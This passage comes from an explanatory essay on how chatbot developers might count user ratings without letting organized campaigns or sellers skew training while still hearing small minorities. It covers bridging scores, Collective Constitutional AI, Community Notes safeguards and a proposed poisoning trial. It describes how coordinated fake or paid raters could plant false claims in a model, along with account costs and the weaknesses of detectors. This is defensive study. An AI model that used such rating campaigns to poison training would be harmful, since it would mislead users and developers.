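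Also, only groups that fall on one side of the scale have a veto. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen have kidney disease and need the sentence about the risk. Kidney patients vote for every party, so they fall on both sides of the scale. If the other 95% on each side want to remove the sentence, the removal scores i_n = 0.68 and f_n = 0 and passes easily, so bridging protects the patients no better than a majority vote did.

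A second scale, for health, might help kidney patients. But Selvam and colleagues warned that additional scales can pick up differences that don't matter, such as writing style or a taste for humor. The developer could instead require kidney patients' agreement, but that again raises the question of who chooses the groups.

Thumbs ratings also raise a practical problem, because many people rate the same note but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer. The developer would have to show identical answers to many people or treat similar answers as one. It would also have to estimate each user's political position from her ratings, and many users would object to that.

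### Asking a recruited sample

A developer avoids much of this by choosing whom to ask. The ten supplement sellers have 5,000 employees among fifty million users. A random panel of 1,000 users would include an average of 0.1 of these employees, so the sellers couldn't influence the panel by organizing their staff.

Anthropic tried a version of this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could propose their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

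They didn't simply pick the statements with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' approval rates:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement that 90% of each group liked scored 0.81. One that everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group liked had about the same overall approval but scored 0.70. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first became a rule. When everyone in the larger group liked a statement, 28% of the smaller group, or only about a tenth of all participants, could block it.

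Rules become easier to veto as the number of groups grows. A rule with 90% approval in each group scores 0.73 with three groups, which just passes, but 0.66 with four, which fails. Software that finds more divisions among people therefore lets fewer rules pass. However, participants didn't know one another, so they had little chance to agree on what to block.

Researchers then trained two models that differed only in their written rules. One used the public's rules and the other used Anthropic's own.

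- About half the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.
- The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability.
- The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them found little difference in how helpful they were.

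The disability rule shows that a panel of ordinary people can help a minority when doing so barely affects anyone else. The ibuprofen sentence is a harder case because other users find it a nuisance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose govern everyone. The two-group score addresses this objection for a minority large enough to form one of the groups, but not for a minority as small as the 50 kidney patients.

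The researchers also kept much of the control. They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's rules, though they doubted that these made much difference. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a written rule couldn't give the model that ability. They set the cut-off so that the public's document would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The length of Anthropic's document therefore determined how much support an idea from the public needed.

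Recruitment also excluded anyone who had not both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor answers. Many Americans did not meet this requirement in 2023, yet a chatbot used by a hospital or a benefits office affects them as well.

OpenAI's 2025 consultation of about 1,000 people required participants to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own languages. About a third lived in the United States. OpenAI chose the prompts and had models write all four answers that participants ranked for each one. The consultation led to updated guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI also acknowledged that participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety.

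A small sample will sometimes miss a small minority entirely. If one user in a thousand has a particular rare disease, there is a 37% chance that a panel of 1,000 includes nobody who has it. The developer could recruit 200 patients separately and ask them about the rules that affect them. A patients' association would be the obvious place to find them, though it might send its most loyal members.

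X lets anyone rate a note, but it also calculates a second score from only the ratings it solicited. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. Selvam and colleagues estimated that if X drew on a random 1% of raters, a manipulator would need a hundred times as many accounts. A chatbot developer could run the same check by asking random users to rate particular answers.

The same check can limit the influence of people who know something the randomly sampled raters don't. If the epilepsy charity's members rate the advice about the spoon poorly, and the random raters find the answer clear and helpful, the two scores will differ for a good reason. The developer should treat a large difference as a reason to review the answer, not as proof that the volunteers cheated.

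### Limiting accounts and checking identities

A cap on the number of ratings counted per account would restrain a lone operator, but it can hurt the people who care most about subjects that few people rate. If three patients with a rare disease give ten ratings each and nobody else rates the subject, a cap of five cuts the evidence from 30 ratings to 15.

X uses a gentler rule. It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, probably about 1,150 people. If the score then drops too low, the note needs more ratings. These raters still count, but they can't decide the result by themselves. A chatbot developer could likewise test whether a change in the model's behavior persists without the ratings of its most active users.

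Caps work only if developers also check identity. X requires raters to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues estimated that each account would cost about $3 a month and that manipulating a single note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone plans. At that price, 200 accounts cost $600 a month, which would deter a bored teenager but not a supplement seller with $200,000 a year at stake.

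Phone checks don't stop a coalition of real people, and stricter checks, such as requiring an identity document, would also exclude honest raters, as Selvam and colleagues acknowledged. People who share a phone would struggle to qualify, and undocumented migrants would have good reason not to try. The developer could limit the damage by asking for proof only when ratings on a subject show signs of manipulation and by letting organizations vouch for members who can't safely identify themselves.

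### Telling a campaign from a community

X tries to detect coordination by searching for raters who repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and it may discard their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. Selvam and colleagues expected detection to work best against groups that reuse their accounts, because each campaign makes the pattern clearer.

Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, studied detection in a simulated recommender system with 200 users and 1,000 items, where coordinated accounts promoted a small set of items. When the system lowered the ranking of items with suspiciously synchronized activity, ordinary users saw fewer of the promoted items in all six settings tested. Adding variety to the recommendations, or penalizing similar content, often had no effect or made matters worse.

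They assumed that the system detected synchronized activity without error, which no real developer can achieve. They also warned that people synchronize for good reasons, such as civic campaigns, fan activity and emergency response, and that detectors can mistake unfamiliar but legitimate activity for manipulation.

Even a good detector can silence more communities than campaigns if most bursts of similar ratings are honest. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 bursts in a year, 50 of them from fake accounts or paid raters. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 45 campaigns and 95 honest bursts. If the developer automatically deletes every flagged burst, about two-thirds of the deleted bursts will be honest.

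Better software won't fully separate organized communities from campaigns, because the two can produce identical ratings. Kidney patients alerted by a newsletter to bad ibuprofen advice could all mark it down in the same week, just as employees of supplement sellers might mark down a warning about supplements.

The developer can use account records to check whether the raters are separate people. If the complaint concerns a fact, staff can ask the model about it a few thousand times and have a doctor check the answers. This test would support the patients' complaint and refute the sellers', whatever either group's motives.

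When a dispute is about values, detecting coordination doesn't tell a developer how much weight to give a group's ratings. If a preacher asks his congregation to mark down answers about contraception, the raters are real people with sincere views, but they are also part of an organized campaign. The developer could compare their ratings with those of a random sample, and read their reasons as it would read a written comment.

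Li and colleagues recommended using signs of coordination to slow a campaign down, audit it or look for other evidence, rather than to suppress it automatically. A chatbot developer could keep a suspicious burst of ratings out of training until someone has checked it. Valve's rule for reviews instead discards honest ones along with the rest. Li and colleagues also wanted researchers to examine appeals and compare error rates across communities. Chatbot users can't appeal, because they never learn that the developer ignored their ratings. The developer could at least tell users when it has set aside their ratings on a subject, and publish how often it later reversed such decisions.

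### Asking groups to declare themselves

A developer could also ask people to say when an organization has prompted them to rate or comment. Disclosure is one of the tests for acceptable influence, and it would let the developer count a campaign as one well-supported request instead of 2,500 independent opinions.

Groups have little reason to declare their ratings if declared ratings count for less than undeclared ones. The sellers would gain by not declaring theirs, and only scrupulous groups would lose influence. The developer has to offer something in return for declaring, such as a named member of staff who will read the group's evidence and reply by a fixed date.

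That offer would appeal most to groups with good evidence, such as the epilepsy charity. If such groups usually declared themselves, the developer would have more reason to suspect groups that did not.

A rule requiring groups to declare coordinated ratings would hurt informal communities most. A member of a patients' forum who writes "please mark this answer down" may not think of herself as running a campaign. If the developer later finds the coordination, it may mistake her ignorance of the rule for deceit. A question beside the rating button asking whether someone had suggested the rating would catch some of these cases. The developer could also let an undeclared group explain itself before discarding its ratings.

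### A trial that would measure both errors

The simulations of Community Notes measured how well a rule resists manipulation, but they can't show whether the same rule would silence an honest minority in an AI feedback system. The developer could test this by adding such a group to the experiment in which a harmless false claim is planted in private copies of its model.

1. The developer finds a real error that affects a small group, such as bad advice on seizures, and confirms the correct answer with specialists.
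2. It recruits 500 members of the epilepsy charity to rate answers about seizures honestly. It pays 500 other people to promote the false claim with their ratings. Both groups use their own accounts and finish within the same week.
3. It trains one copy of the model for each counting rule, mixing both sets of ratings into an ordinary batch. The rules would include a plain count, a cap per account, bridging, a check against a random sample, automatic deletion of coordinated ratings, and human review of them.
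4. Staff ask each copy 2,000 open questions on each subject. They record how often it gives the correct advice and how often it repeats the false claim.

With 2,000 questions, staff could estimate a rate of 10% to within about 1.3 percentage points. Training results also vary between runs, so the developer should train several copies under each rule. It should then repeat the trial with groups of 50 and 200, since a few hundred hostile ratings were enough to shift small models in the laboratory.

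| False claim spreads | Seizure advice improves | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rule lets in campaigns and communities alike |
| No | No | The rule stops manipulation by ignoring minorities |
| No | Yes | The rule separates them, at least on questions of fact |
| Yes | No | The rule does harm and the developer should drop it |

Automatic deletion would probably produce the second result, because both groups behave alike. Human review has the best chance of producing the third, but it takes staff time, so the developer should also record how many hours each correct decision took. If no rule produced the third result, the developer would have to stop relying on ratings to hear from small groups. It could then strictly limit ratings and give those groups a separate channel for submitting evidence.

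The trial would leave disputes such as the one over contraception unresolved, since no specialist can confirm the right answer. For those, the developer could recruit a panel, give it several days and the arguments of both sides, and use its conclusions as the standard. A rating rule would do well if it kept organized ratings from moving the model further from the panel's view, but let through any objection the panel accepted after hearing the reasons for it.
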